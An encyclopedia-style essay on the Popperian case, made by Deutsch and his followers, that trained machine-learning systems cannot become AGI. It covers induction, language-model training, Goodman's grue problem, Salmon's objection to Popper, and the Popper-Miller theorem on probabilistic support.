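# The Popperian argument that machine learning cannot produce artificial general intelligence

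## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The Popperian argument about machine learning belongs to the theory of knowledge. Its proponents hold that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that no amount of training on data can give a computer program that ability. The argument is named after Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher of science, who held that people never arrive at general knowledge by generalising from what they have observed. Instead, they guess and then look for errors in their guesses. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation at Oxford, applied this idea to machines. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible, but that the systems people now build by training are neither examples of it nor early versions of it, and are a poor model for thinking about its dangers.

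Deutsch made the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and then in "Creative Blocks", an essay in the online magazine Aeon (2012). After machine learning had come to dominate the field, Deutsch extended the argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) to the whole practice of training programs to hit a set target. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast on Deutsch's ideas, has since applied it to language models and to forecasts of AI catastrophe. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024), by a tax lawyer and a researcher in medical AI, is the most orderly academic version. All of them work within critical rationalism, the philosophy of Popper and his successors, which holds that knowledge grows by guessing and eliminating errors, and that nothing is ever justified.

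### Induction, Hume and Popper

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to a general claim or to a claim about unseen cases. For example, someone who has seen a thousand swans, all white, might conclude that all swans are white, or only that the next swan will be white.

In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies generalising from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic alone does not justify it, because a thousand white swans can be followed by a black one without contradiction. Adding the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones might close the gap, but that premise is itself a general claim about the world and needs its own support. It cannot be proved by logic, since a world whose regularities break down tomorrow is conceivable. Arguing from experience that the premise will keep holding because it has held so far is circular, since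 that argument also generalises from observed cases to unobserved ones. Hume concluded that people generalise out of habit, without rational justification. Philosophers have since offered many replies but have not agreed on one.

Popper accepted that induction has no justification, but denied that anyone needs induction. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan proves, by ordinary deduction, that they are not. So people can learn from observation without induction if they first guess a theory and then use observations to reject it if it is false. It does not matter where the guess came from. A theory that survives its tests is still a guess, and in Popper's view the tests do not even make it more probable. He also went further than Hume and held that induction never takes place, in science or in the mind, and that what looks like induction is always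 guessing and correction. This thesis, anti-inductivism, is the one that matters for AI, because if induction merely lacked a justification, a machine could still carry it out and get useful knowledge from it, much as Hume thought people do.

### How a language model is made

Machine learning means setting a program's adjustable numbers by automatically correcting them against data or a score, instead of writing the program's rules by hand. Velthoven and Marcus explain it with a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The program guesses at each labelled picture, a formula penalises wrong guesses, and the numbers are adjusted to make the same mistake a little less likely.

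A large language model comes about in the same way, with text in place of pictures. It is a neural network, in effect one very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Text goes in as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and out comes a probability for every token that might follow. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training consists of showing the network real text, piece by piece, and measuring how badly it predicted what came next. The usual measure, the loss, is

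$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token in position $t$. If the network gave the true next word a probability of 0.2, the loss at that point is about 1.61; at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.69. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

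$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

with $\eta$ a small number that sets the size of the step. The process repeats over an enormous body of text. Nobody writes in a rule of grammar or a fact about dogs. If the finished network handles either correctly, that is because doing so lowered the loss.

The result is a system that continues text. To get one that answers questions and carries out tasks, developers add a stage of training by reward. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it, each one a random draw from its own probabilities. Then something scores the attempts. It may be a person, or a second network that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as running the code that the model wrote. The weights then shift so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The quantity to push up is the expected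 score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ an attempt and $r$ the score.

The prediction stage trains a system to match existing text, whereas the reward stage need not provide an example answer to copy. Under reward, the system generates its own varied attempts, and the score is used only to select among them, which looks at least superficially like Popper's trial and error. Velthoven and Marcus's account of how generative models learn covers prediction but omits reward. They rest part of their case on the claim that such models aim to produce samples resembling their training data, which fairly describes only the prediction stage. Deutsch objects to reward on separate grounds, arguing that whoever fixes the score in advance has already fixed what counts as success.

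### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nothing, human or machine, ever derives general knowledge from data.
2. Machine learning derives its results from data, or tries to.
3. General intelligence is the creation of new explanations by conjecture and criticism.
4. That ability comes whole or not at all.
5. Hence trained systems are not AGI, and they are not steps towards it.
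6. Hence arguments about AI risk that take trained systems as their model are misdirected.

The first premise is Popper's anti-inductivism. In the abridged version of "Creative Blocks" published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch quotes Popper's version of this premise, "there is no such thing as instruction from without", and applies it both to programming an AGI and to raising children.

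For the second, Velthoven and Marcus point out that each example nudges a probability up or down inside the cat-and-dog program, which ends up behaving as if it held a general rule. They say such programs tend to fail on pictures unlike the ones they trained on, and compare them to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which learns from daily feeding to welcome the farmer and still welcomes him on the day he comes to kill it. Deutsch's own 2019 version is narrower. It targets Bayesian updating, which means using the rules of probability to revise how likely given hypotheses are when evidence arrives. He says updating can tune or choose among guesses that someone has already made, but cannot produce a new one. Hall makes the same charge more broadly in his talk *AI and philosophy of science*. He finds the mistake in the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on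 the dangers of advanced AI, and among enthusiasts for faster AI development.

If the first premise is true, nothing performs induction, including machine learning, so its successes on cases it never met in training must have some other source. Hall seems to see this, since an episode of his podcast ToKCast is titled *Deep learning is not "inductive"* (2025). That is why the second premise needs the words "or tries to". But those words weaken the premise, because people who try to do something impossible may succeed at something else, and a method that its designers describe as induction may in fact be a kind of guessing and correcting. A defender of the argument therefore has to show what trained systems actually do, since the engineers' description doesn't settle it.

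The third premise is that the missing element is explanation, meaning an account of what is there and why it behaves as it does. People use explanations in everyday tasks as well as in science. In Deutsch's example, a prehistoric onlooker watches someone cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling, and has to guess what each action is for in order to copy the process. As a scientific example, Velthoven and Marcus cite general relativity, which describes gravity as curved spacetime rather than a force and so was not a rearrangement of Newton's theory.

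Without the fourth premise, the argument would prove much less, because a trained system might have a little of the ability and gain more with further training. Deutsch rules this out with his idea of a universal explainer, an entity that can create any explanation that can be created. He holds that every human is one and that no ape or existing program is. He therefore compares people who expect AGI to arrive without anyone understanding it to people who expect a skyscraper to take off once it is tall enough, and Velthoven and Marcus repeat the comparison.

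Velthoven and Marcus go beyond the fifth step and say that current work is moving away from AGI. The support for this comes from Deutsch's remarks on chess. Deutsch writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the search more tightly to lines that lead to a fixed goal, and he says much the same of AI in general. This describes chess engines reasonably well but fits language models badly. One round of training on general text produces a single system that can translate, program and discuss law. Training does concentrate the system's probabilities on some continuations at the expense of others, but "narrowing" poorly describes a process that produces such a range of abilities.

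The sixth step also assumes that only a creator of explanations could be dangerous in the ways the risk arguments describe. Followers of Deutsch often don't address this assumption. In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a convert moves straight from the claim that language models cannot originate theories to the claim that the usual story of AI danger is confused. An essay in *Glass Bead* discusses why "superintelligence folklores" so easily take over inductive models of intelligence. Neither shows that a system that cannot create explanations would be harmless.

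### Two meanings of AGI

Much of the disagreement depends on what "AGI" means. According to the survey _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence_ (2025), hype has turned the term into a Rorschach test, with people reading their own ideas into it. Two of its meanings matter here.

In the performance sense, AGI is a system that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. Companies and forecasters usually mean something like this. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. One can test whether a system is an AGI in this sense by giving it the tasks.

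Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean a program that is a universal explainer, chooses its own aims and is therefore a person. His 2012 essay defines the term so that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people does not qualify. The 2019 essay again uses chess to illustrate the difference. An AGI could learn to win, but it could also decline to play, abandon a winning line halfway through for a more interesting one, or invent another game. He writes that it has no "fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. He suggests the acronym DATA, for Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application, in contrast to the "Totally Obedient Moron" of old computer primers.

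A system could therefore outdo every living mathematician and still not be an AGI in the person sense, and Deutsch would not be contradicting anyone who announced that AGI in the performance sense had arrived. Confusion arises when someone treats a conclusion about one sense as a conclusion about the other. Velthoven and Marcus do this when they define AGI as artificial intelligence that equals human intelligence and add, in the next sentence, that it would be able to explain anything. Whether equalling human intelligence entails that ability is part of the dispute. A forecaster who infers from high test scores that a system must have purposes of its own makes the same move in the opposite direction.

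### Why Deutsch thinks AGI is possible

Deutsch's argument for the possibility of AGI comes from physics. A brain is a physical object. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can be programmed to emulate, as accurately as one likes, anything the laws of physics require a physical object to do. Therefore some program can do what a brain does, including thinking up explanations. The argument depends mainly on the middle step, the universality of computation, which Deutsch says he proved from quantum theory in the 1980s.

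*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy-of-mind blog Conscious Entities, raises several doubts about this. One is that the proof concerned quantum computers, a broader class than the machines Turing described. This does little to weaken the argument, which is about what is possible in principle, because an ordinary computer can emulate a quantum one, though much more slowly. Another doubt is that some things have no physical description to emulate. Almost anything can serve as a vehicle, for example, and no list of atomic arrangements picks out every game. But if a physical brain recognises games without such a list, so does its emulation.

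The blog's most interesting objection is that recognition has no rules, so no algorithm can perform it. To apply a rule, one must first recognise the things it applies to. If that also took a rule, applying the second rule would require another act of recognition, and so on without end. A commenter answered that the regress can stop at something primitive and hardwired, and someone else in the thread guessed that it stops in "some sort of neural network structure". If so, the objection largely fails, because computers can run neural networks.

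An explanation written down by an emulated physicist would be as good as any other, just as a simulated calculation gives a real sum. The old objection that a simulation is not the thing itself, since a simulated storm gets nothing wet, therefore has little force when applied to explanations.

Universality also limits the rest of the argument. A neural network is a program too, and a large enough one with enough memory could in principle run whatever program AGI turns out to be. Deutsch's case against trained systems must therefore be that training will not find the right settings, not that a network is the wrong kind of object.

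### "Creative Blocks" and its readers

Deutsch opens his 2012 essay by claiming that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody was better placed to program an AGI than Turing had been. He meant AGI in the person sense; in the performance sense, the claim is long out of date. He blamed the failure on bad philosophy. In his view, programmers were thinking of a mind as a device for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, which he compared to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

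In the full Aeon version, Deutsch explains why he thinks the usual methods of programming cannot help. Programmers can specify in advance which outputs of an ordinary program would be acceptable. But if a program is meant to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that physicists infer from the motions of galaxies, a list of acceptable outputs would already contain the explanation, leaving the program nothing to create. In principle, one program could generate hypotheses and another could test them against the data, without any such list. But an unlimited number of hypotheses fit any body of data, so this approach depends on generating good ones, and nobody in 2012 could say how to do that.

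Conscious Entities raised the same difficulty for Popper, who also has to explain which hypotheses to take up in the first place. Deutsch would largely agree, since he thinks nobody can build an AGI until a breakthrough in philosophy shows how people come up with explanations and criticise them. But then it is hard to see how he can be sure that training will not produce this ability. If nobody knows what conjecture consists of, nobody can inspect a trained network and tell that it is absent, so his confidence has to come from the first premise alone.

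The only known case makes this problem worse, because evolution produced human creativity without understanding anything. In 2019 Deutsch considered repeating the process by evolving a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objected on moral grounds, since success would involve vast suffering, but he did not call it impossible.

He was hopeful, though, that the gap was small. He argued that because humans have the ability and apes lack it, the information behind it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that perhaps a single idea is missing. A post on the forum LessWrong, titled *Creative blocks* like his essay, replied that the womb and the surrounding culture might carry part of the information. The inference is also open to doubt because a small genetic change might complete a structure that the shared genes had mostly built. Knowing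 the change alone would then not help much in building the rest.

The essay found readers well outside philosophy. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* recommended it as a must-read. One podcaster returned to university for a master's degree in AI because of it, according to the notes to *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks"*, an episode that reassessed the essay ten years later. The worldview in *AGI isn't close* combines Deutsch's ideas more generally with Popper's and the writer's own. It was an entry for a prize that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered for essays on the fund's view of AI.

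The response on LessWrong was cooler. The post called Deutsch's attack on Bayesianism "valid and interesting", though possibly wrong, and rejected his conclusion that the main obstacle is philosophical. One reader doubted that there was a conflict and called it a "paper tiger". This reader agreed with Deutsch that an AGI must search the infinite set of possible explanations instead of adjusting a few that its programmers had built in, but thought people on the forum already believed this in the form of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the shorter ones. A critical rationalist will not accept this reconciliation, because the scheme is still a form of induction and still assigns probabilities to theories, and Popper denied that either has any part in the growth of knowledge.

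## Popper's case that induction does not exist

Popper (1962), in *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, called induction "a myth". People who repeat the phrase may mean any of three things by it:

1. No inductive inference is valid.
2. Nobody can justify an inductive inference.
3. Nobody, human or animal, ever learns by induction.

An inference is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. The white swan example shows that inductive inferences are not valid, and almost nobody disputes this. The claim that they are not even reasonable is stronger, because an inference can be reasonable without being valid, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Hume argued for this stronger claim on the ground that any justification of induction would be circular. Popper agreed, but he recast the circle as an infinite regress. A principle that justified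 induction could be supported only by another induction, which would need a higher-level principle, and so on. The philosopher of science John Norton finds this version in Popper's notes of 1930–33. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton writes that Popper avoided Hume's circle because he feared that critics would dismiss it as a trick of self-reference, like the sentence "This sentence is false."

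Critical rationalists attach less weight to the second claim than one might expect, because they think nobody can justify anything. David Miller, a student of Popper's, is the strictest of them on this point. He argues in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007) that being rational consists entirely of being open to criticism and responding to it properly, and that surviving criticism does not make an idea more secure.

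The third claim is about how people actually think. It doesn't follow from the other two, so Popper needed a separate argument for it, which he gave. A gambler who expects black after a long run of reds makes an invalid inference that nobody can justify, but he does make it. Hume thought the same was true of induction, so he accepted the first two claims and rejected the third. Some later inductivists held nearly the opposite combination. *Machine Guessing* (Miller, 2011) quotes a 1982 textbook for AI workers whose author thought it hard to find any living inductivist who believed that induction produces hypotheses. They defended its role in judging hypotheses that someone already had.

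### Repetition needs a point of view

Popper doubted on factual grounds Hume's view that repetition produces habits of expectation. He argued that practising a hard piano passage usually makes a person stop attending to it, rather than form a conscious belief, and that one striking experience can be enough to create an expectation. He cited a 1933 report in which an experimenter held a lighted cigarette near the noses of some young puppies. They sniffed it once and fled. A few days later they ran away, sneezing, at the sight of a cigarette or even a rolled piece of white paper.

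The puppies are a problem for Hume, who had to suppose that they were drawing on a long earlier history of repetitions, but they are much less of a problem for induction itself. If induction means generalising from observed cases, it can start from a single case, and the puppies did generalise. Popper also conceded that repetition alone may occasionally create an expectation, as when people notice that a clock has stopped although they had not noticed it ticking. He therefore needs a logical argument to support the word "never" in his thesis.

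Popper's logical argument begins from the fact that no two events are exactly alike, so one event can repeat another only in some respect. The puppies treated a roll of white paper as a repetition of the cigarette. They could instead have responded to the hand that held it, the room, or the hour, and a spider would presumably have responded to something else. A learner must already count certain events as alike before any repetition can affect it. If it had learned to do so from repetition, it would have needed an earlier way of counting events as alike, which leads to a regress. Popper therefore reversed Hume's account, in which repetition leads people to expect regularities. He argued that people find repetitions because they are already looking for regularities. He used to illustrate this by telling physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they had observed,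 and they would ask what he wanted them to observe.

### Miller's argument, with numbers

In *Machine Guessing*, Miller restates this argument using a single example of learning. Someone does *a*, and a welcome result, *c*, follows. To learn from this, the person needs a rule of the form "actions of type X are always followed by outcomes of type Z". But *a* belongs to countless types, such as movements of the left hand, things done before noon, and things done while facing north. Miller grants that the learner may have an inborn expectation of finding some regularity, but neither that expectation nor the experience of *a* and *c* picks out X and Z. Since there are countless ways to generalise from any experience, each with different results, he concludes that "induction" does not name a specific process and is at most a label for many unrelated acts of generalising.

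Miller points to the problem of fitting curves to data as an illustration. Suppose that three measurements give the value 2 at $x=1$, 4 at $x=2$ and 6 at $x=3$. Most people will say the next value is 8. But consider the family of curves

$$y = 2x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

The last term is zero at $x=1$, 2 and 3, so the curve passes through all three points for any value of $c$. At $x=4$ the brackets multiply to $3\times2\times1=6$, so the prediction is $8+6c$.

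| Choice of $c$ | Values at 1, 2 and 3 | Value at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 14 |
| −1 | 2, 4, 6 | 2 |

For any fourth value, there is a $c$ that predicts it. A fourth measurement of 8 eliminates every curve in this family except the straight line, but it still leaves all the curves $y = 2x + k\sin(\pi x)$, which agree with the line at every whole number and disagree in between. At $x=3.5$, the line gives 7 and these curves give $7-k$.

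Choosing the simplest curve does not settle the prediction, because which curve looks simplest depends on the quantities used to describe the data. Let $z$ stand for $y-(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$. The three measurements of $z$ are again 2, 4 and 6, but now the curve with $c=1$ is the straight line $z=2x$, and the curve that was straight before is bent. Someone who described the data using $z$ would call 14 the natural prediction for $y$.

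Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for descriptions in words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we generalise from "green", we predict that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, but if we generalise from "grue", we predict that it will be blue. Both predictions rest on the same observations and the same form of inference. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't disqualify it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if first examined before 2030, green otherwise) would need a date to define "green", as "grue if first examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise".

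Goodman's solution was that people rightly generalise with words that have long been used in generalisations, such as "green" but not "grue". This may well describe what people do, but the learner still prefers certain words before examining the emeralds, which is enough for Miller's argument.

### Impossible, or only impossible without prior expectations?

The argument so far looks sound to both methodical inductivists and Popperians. Observations alone do not determine a generalisation, so anyone who generalises must rely on something besides the observations. It may not follow that nobody ever generalises from observations.

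If a learner expects the three measurements to lie on a straight line, she can deduce the line from the first two points and use the third to test it. A Popperian can say that she guessed "it's a straight line" and deduced the rest, so no induction took place. An inductivist can say that she started from two observed cases and ended with a claim about all the unobserved ones, which is what "induction" means. Both descriptions are correct. Her guess gave only the form of the law. She got the 2 in $y=2x$ from the data, and would have arrived at $y=3x$ if the first two measurements had been 3 and 6.

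In discussing an "induction machine", Popper came close to admitting that learning by repetition occurs. He had no doubt that engineers could build a device that learns the laws of a simple world, such as a sequence of coloured counters, from repetition. But he argued that its builders would have decided beforehand what the machine's world contains, which things in it count as similar and what kinds of law it can find. Popper thought this saved his theory. It is consistent with his claim that learning by repetition presupposes a framework, but not with his claim that no such learning takes place, unless one refuses to call anything that happens inside a framework "learning".

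The regress argument faces a similar difficulty. Popper stopped his own version of the regress by tracing each hypothesis back to earlier ones, and those to inborn expectations. For example, a newborn baby "expects", without being conscious of it, that someone will feed it. A follower of Hume can stop the regress in the same way, by saying that animals are born with a sense of which things resemble which and that repetition teaches them more from there. She has to give up the idea that all knowledge comes from experience, but she can still hold that a good deal of it does, through induction.

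Miller replies that experience never suggests a hypothesis and can only exclude one. He applies this to a hard case, a child learning to talk. He grants that it would be "fantastic" to deny experience a role there, since what the child hears determines which language it ends up speaking. On his view, experience must do this by eliminating the child's wrong guesses. If a learner has 32 candidates and experience excludes 31 of them, the learner knows exactly as much as if someone had told it the answer. Exclusion is a serious handicap only when the right candidate is not on the list, because experience can then only rule out every candidate, and the learner has to be "lucky" enough, in Miller's word, for a better conjecture to turn up.

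The argument seems to have real force here. Miller thinks it incredible that people inherit all their knowledge of regularities, and he is surely right, since nobody inherits the concept of an electron. Somebody had to come up with that way of classifying events, and generalising within the existing types would not have produced it. An inductivist has to explain how new types arise. Popper's explanation, that people guess them, lacks detail, but it does at least identify what needs explaining.

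Norton accepts most of the premises but rejects the conclusion. He agrees that no universal rule separates good inductive inferences from bad ones, and thinks the philosophers of the 1930s, including Popper, were wrong to assume that induction would need such a rule. On his "material" theory, each inference is justified by some fact about its own subject. Darwin argued from what pigeon breeders achieve by selecting birds to what nature might achieve by selecting animals. This inference is good because pigeons and other animals all have heritable traits that affect their survival, not because it fits a general schema for analogies. If someone asks what supports that fact, Norton points to further evidence and further facts, and in a mature science each of these is supported by others. A Popperian will answer that all of them are then conjectural. They may be, in the sense that they could all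 be mistaken, but this only repeats the second of the three claims. It doesn't refute Norton's observation that scientists do argue from evidence to theory, and rely on particular background facts when they do.

Miller's argument proves the third claim for learning from experience alone, but Popper made the claim about all learning, which the argument does not prove.

### Deutsch's two further charges

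Deutsch thinks the usual objections to inductivism are too weak, because critics who object that observations don't entail theories have already accepted too much of the inductivist view of what theories are. He makes two criticisms in the first chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019) quotes at length.

His first objection is that inductivism is meant to explain how scientists predict experiences, whereas most scientific knowledge is about things nobody experiences. Astrophysics explains what stars consist of, why they shine and how they formed, but nobody has lived through a billion years or been present at the Big Bang. Generalising from dots of light in the night sky only leads to more dots of light. Someone has to come up with the theory that a star is a ball of hydrogen undergoing fusion, and the predictions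 about dots then follow from that theory.

This argument is decisive against induction in the narrow sense, the step from "these swans are white" to "all swans are white", because the conclusion contains only terms already in the premises. Modern inductivists usually mean something broader. Norton counts inference to the best explanation as inductive and gives Darwin as an example. Darwin inferred an unobserved history from observed facts, arguing in later editions of the *Origin of Species* that a false theory would hardly explain so many large classes of facts so well. Miller replies that this kind of inference chooses among explanations people have already thought of but does not produce them. Deutsch's charge therefore holds against induction as a source of explanatory theories, but not as a way of judging them.

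The second objection is to the principle that the future will resemble the past. Often it doesn't, and scientists can predict this in advance. Physicists had worked out the conditions for a nuclear explosion before anyone saw one in 1945. For thousands of years people who tried to fly fell, until they found good theories about flight. Even sunrise, a standard example of a regularity, happens about every ninety minutes for an astronaut in low orbit, and people knew this before anyone had been there.

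An inductivist may reply that the future did resemble the past in these cases, since the same laws of nature held throughout. Deutsch calls this empty because any proposed law, true or false, implies that the future will resemble the past in obeying it. The principle that the future resembles the past therefore cannot help anyone choose between laws. This is Goodman's problem in another form. Emeralds in 2031 will resemble today's either in being green or in being grue, and the principle is compatible with both.

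The point is correct, and it counts against a principle of induction that people could use to derive theories, but it does not show that past cases were irrelevant to the predictions. The physicists who predicted the bomb's behaviour used quantities they had measured in the laboratory, such as how readily uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, and assumed that these would be the same in the bomb. They used their theory to identify which features of the past would carry over, but their predictions still depended on some features carrying over.

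### Acting on well-tested theories

The philosopher Wesley Salmon opened his best-known criticism of Popper with a story that Deutsch could have used. A physicist on an aeroplane asks a boy with a helium balloon which way it will drift when the plane accelerates. The boy says backwards, and so do the adults nearby, who have only ever seen things thrown back. The physicist says forwards, and he wins a bet with a stewardess who thinks he is wrong. Salmon asks why it was rational for the physicist to bet on his theory if, as Popper held, its past successes are no reason to think that it will succeed this time.

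Salmon (1981) argues in *Rational Prediction* that observation reports are about the past and by themselves imply nothing about the future, so making a prediction also requires a general theory. But a great many theories have survived every test so far, and they make incompatible predictions, as the curves through the three points do. Popper advises preferring the theory with the highest degree of "corroboration", his term for how well a theory has stood up to severe tests. He also insists that corroboration describes only past performance and has no bearing on future performance. Salmon's objection is that if Popper is right about this, corroboration gives no grounds for choosing one prediction over another, and if he is wrong, preferring corroborated theories is a form of induction.

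Popper's friend John Watkins answered that someone who must act on one of two theories may as well choose the better corroborated one, having nothing else to go on. Salmon replied that there are other ways to choose, such as tossing a coin or picking the theory with fewer letters. Watkins must mean that there is no other rational way to choose, but the question was whether choosing by corroboration is rational.

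Popper changed his wording over the years. In *Science* he said that there is nothing irrational in relying on well-tested theories for practical purposes. By 1974, in a passage that Salmon quotes, he said that nobody should "rely" on any theory, but that people should prefer the best-tested one as a basis for action, because he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon replied that if no method has anything to recommend it, one might equally say that there is nothing more rational than believing fortune cookies. Hans Reichenbach, Salmon's teacher, had defended *induction* in much the same way in the 1930s. He argued that nobody can justify induction, but that if any method of predicting works, induction will. It is hard to see why this kind of defence would be good enough for Popper's method but not for induction.

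Miller thinks that Popper's answer was wrong because he accepted a misguided question. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014), he argues that people do not act "on the basis of" theories, but think of things they might do and then use theories to find fault with these proposals. The more well-tested laws they have, the fewer proposals survive, so having many unrefuted laws is a help rather than a problem.

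Alan Forrester (2020), an admirer of Deutsch, illustrates how this is supposed to work in his blog post *Salmon on rational prediction*. A reader objected that on Popper's view, a woman on an upper floor might as well flip a coin to decide between taking the lift and jumping out of the window. Forrester answered that, according to an unrefuted theory, she will be hurt if she jumps. The idea that she can jump safely contradicts that theory and so counts as refuted.

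This does not settle the matter, because the ordinary theory about falling is not the only unrefuted one. The theory that falls from upper floors injure people until midnight tonight and are harmless afterwards has passed every test that the ordinary theory has passed. The theory that lifts are safe until midnight and deadly afterwards has also survived its tests. If every law that has survived its tests can be used to criticise the woman's options, then taking the lift tomorrow is ruled out along with leaving by the window, and Miller's abundance of laws leaves her with no option. What he says elsewhere about learning from experience does not help her choose. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, Miller says that when an observation contradicts theory A but not theory C, we may deduce that A should not be preferred to C as regards truth. When observation contradicts neither, we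 may deduce nothing.

Critical rationalists can dismiss the midnight theories because they don't explain why midnight should matter, and any other hour would have done as well. This is a good criticism of them as explanations, but Salmon would ask why the better explanation should also be the better guide to tomorrow. The Popperian's final reply is that the better explanation already implies what will happen tomorrow, that nobody has an outstanding criticism of it, and that asking for a further reason is asking for a justification, which nobody can have for anything. This position is consistent, but it involves a standing policy of acting on the theories that did best under past criticism. Popper could call that policy a rule of method instead of an inference, but an inductivist would have trouble distinguishing the conduct of someone who follows it from induction.

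Philosophers who have examined these replies mostly side with Salmon on this point, including some sympathetic to Popper. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) argues that Popper's advice about action contradicts his own solution to the problem of induction, and looks for a replacement within his theory of knowledge. In *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, Schramm says critical rationalists can either have no solution, as he thinks is the case for Miller, or return to what he calls "Good Old Induction".

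Suppose a doctor has two treatments. One has worked in nine cases out of ten and the other in six out of ten, and no theory rules out either for the patient. The common-sense choice is the first. Miller writes that whether a deductivist may agree is perhaps the most difficult question deductivism faces, and he claims only to have begun to address it. Inductivists answer that the record makes the first treatment more likely to work. Popper denied that evidence can give this kind of support, and in the 1980s he and Miller published a theorem meant to prove that it cannot.

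## Whether evidence can make a theory more probable

The usual modern defence of learning from data is Bayesian. Bayesians hold that observations can make a general claim more probable without proving it, and that a high enough probability is all anyone needs to act. If they are right, a machine could learn general truths from data by calculating probabilities, and the first premise of the Popperian argument would be hard to defend.

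*Why I'm not a Bayesian*, a critical post on LessWrong, lists what the position involves. An ideal reasoner gives every proposition a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences obey the axioms of probability, and the reasoner revises them by Bayes's rule when evidence arrives:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the probability of hypothesis $H$ before the evidence $E$ (the prior), and $P(H\mid E)$ is its probability afterwards. Suppose one coin in a hundred has heads on both sides, and someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The probability that it is two-headed starts at 1%. One head raises it to about 2%, and ten heads in a row raise it to about 91%.

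If a hypothesis entails the evidence, then $P(E\mid H)=1$, and Bayes' rule divides the prior by $P(E)$. This makes the hypothesis more probable unless its prior was 0 or 1 or the evidence was already certain ($P(E)=1$). Popper accepted this arithmetic but denied that the increase was inductive.

### The Popper–Miller theorem

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, a two-page note in Nature, asked which part of a hypothesis the evidence supports. They began by splitting $H$ into two statements that are jointly equivalent to it:

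$$H \equiv (H \lor E)\land(H\lor\lnot E)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". The statement "$H$ or $E$" follows from $E$. The statement "$H$ or not-$E$" is equivalent to "if $E$, then $H$", and it is the weakest statement that implies $H$ when combined with $E$, so Popper and Miller took it to be everything in $H$ that goes beyond $E$.

Let $s(X)=P(X\mid E)-P(X)$ be the amount by which $E$ raises the probability of $X$. For any two statements, the sum of their probabilities equals the probability that both are true plus the probability that at least one is. At least one of the two parts of $H$ must be true, whatever happens, so

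$$P(H\lor E)+P(H\lor\lnot E)=P(H)+1$$

The same equation holds for the probabilities given $E$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$s(H)=s(H\lor E)+s(H\lor\lnot E)$$

Once $E$ is known, "$H$ or $E$" is certain, so its probability rises by $1-P(H\lor E)$. "$H$ or not-$E$" is false only if $E$ is true and $H$ is false, so its probability beforehand is $1-P(E)\,(1-P(H\mid E))$. Afterwards only $H$ can make it true, and its probability is $P(H\mid E)$. The change is therefore

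$$s(H\lor\lnot E)=P(H\mid E)-1+P(E)\,(1-P(H\mid E))=-(1-P(E))\,(1-P(H\mid E))$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so the change is never positive. It is zero only if $E$ was certain beforehand or makes $H$ certain.

Take one throw of a fair die, where $H$ is "six" and $E$ is "even".

| Statement | Throws that make it true | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
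| $H$ or $E$ | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| $H$ or not-$E$ | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

"Six" has become more likely, but the entire increase comes from "even", which the observer can deduce from the evidence. The part that supposedly goes beyond the evidence has become less likely, with its probability falling from 2/3 to 1/3. Because the result holds for every hypothesis and all evidence, Popper and Miller concluded that probabilistic support is always deductive. They called this "completely devastating" to the inductive reading of probability.

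The probability of "six or odd" falls because learning that the number is even rules out the three odd numbers, any of which would have made the statement true. The six remains possible and is now more likely than it was before.

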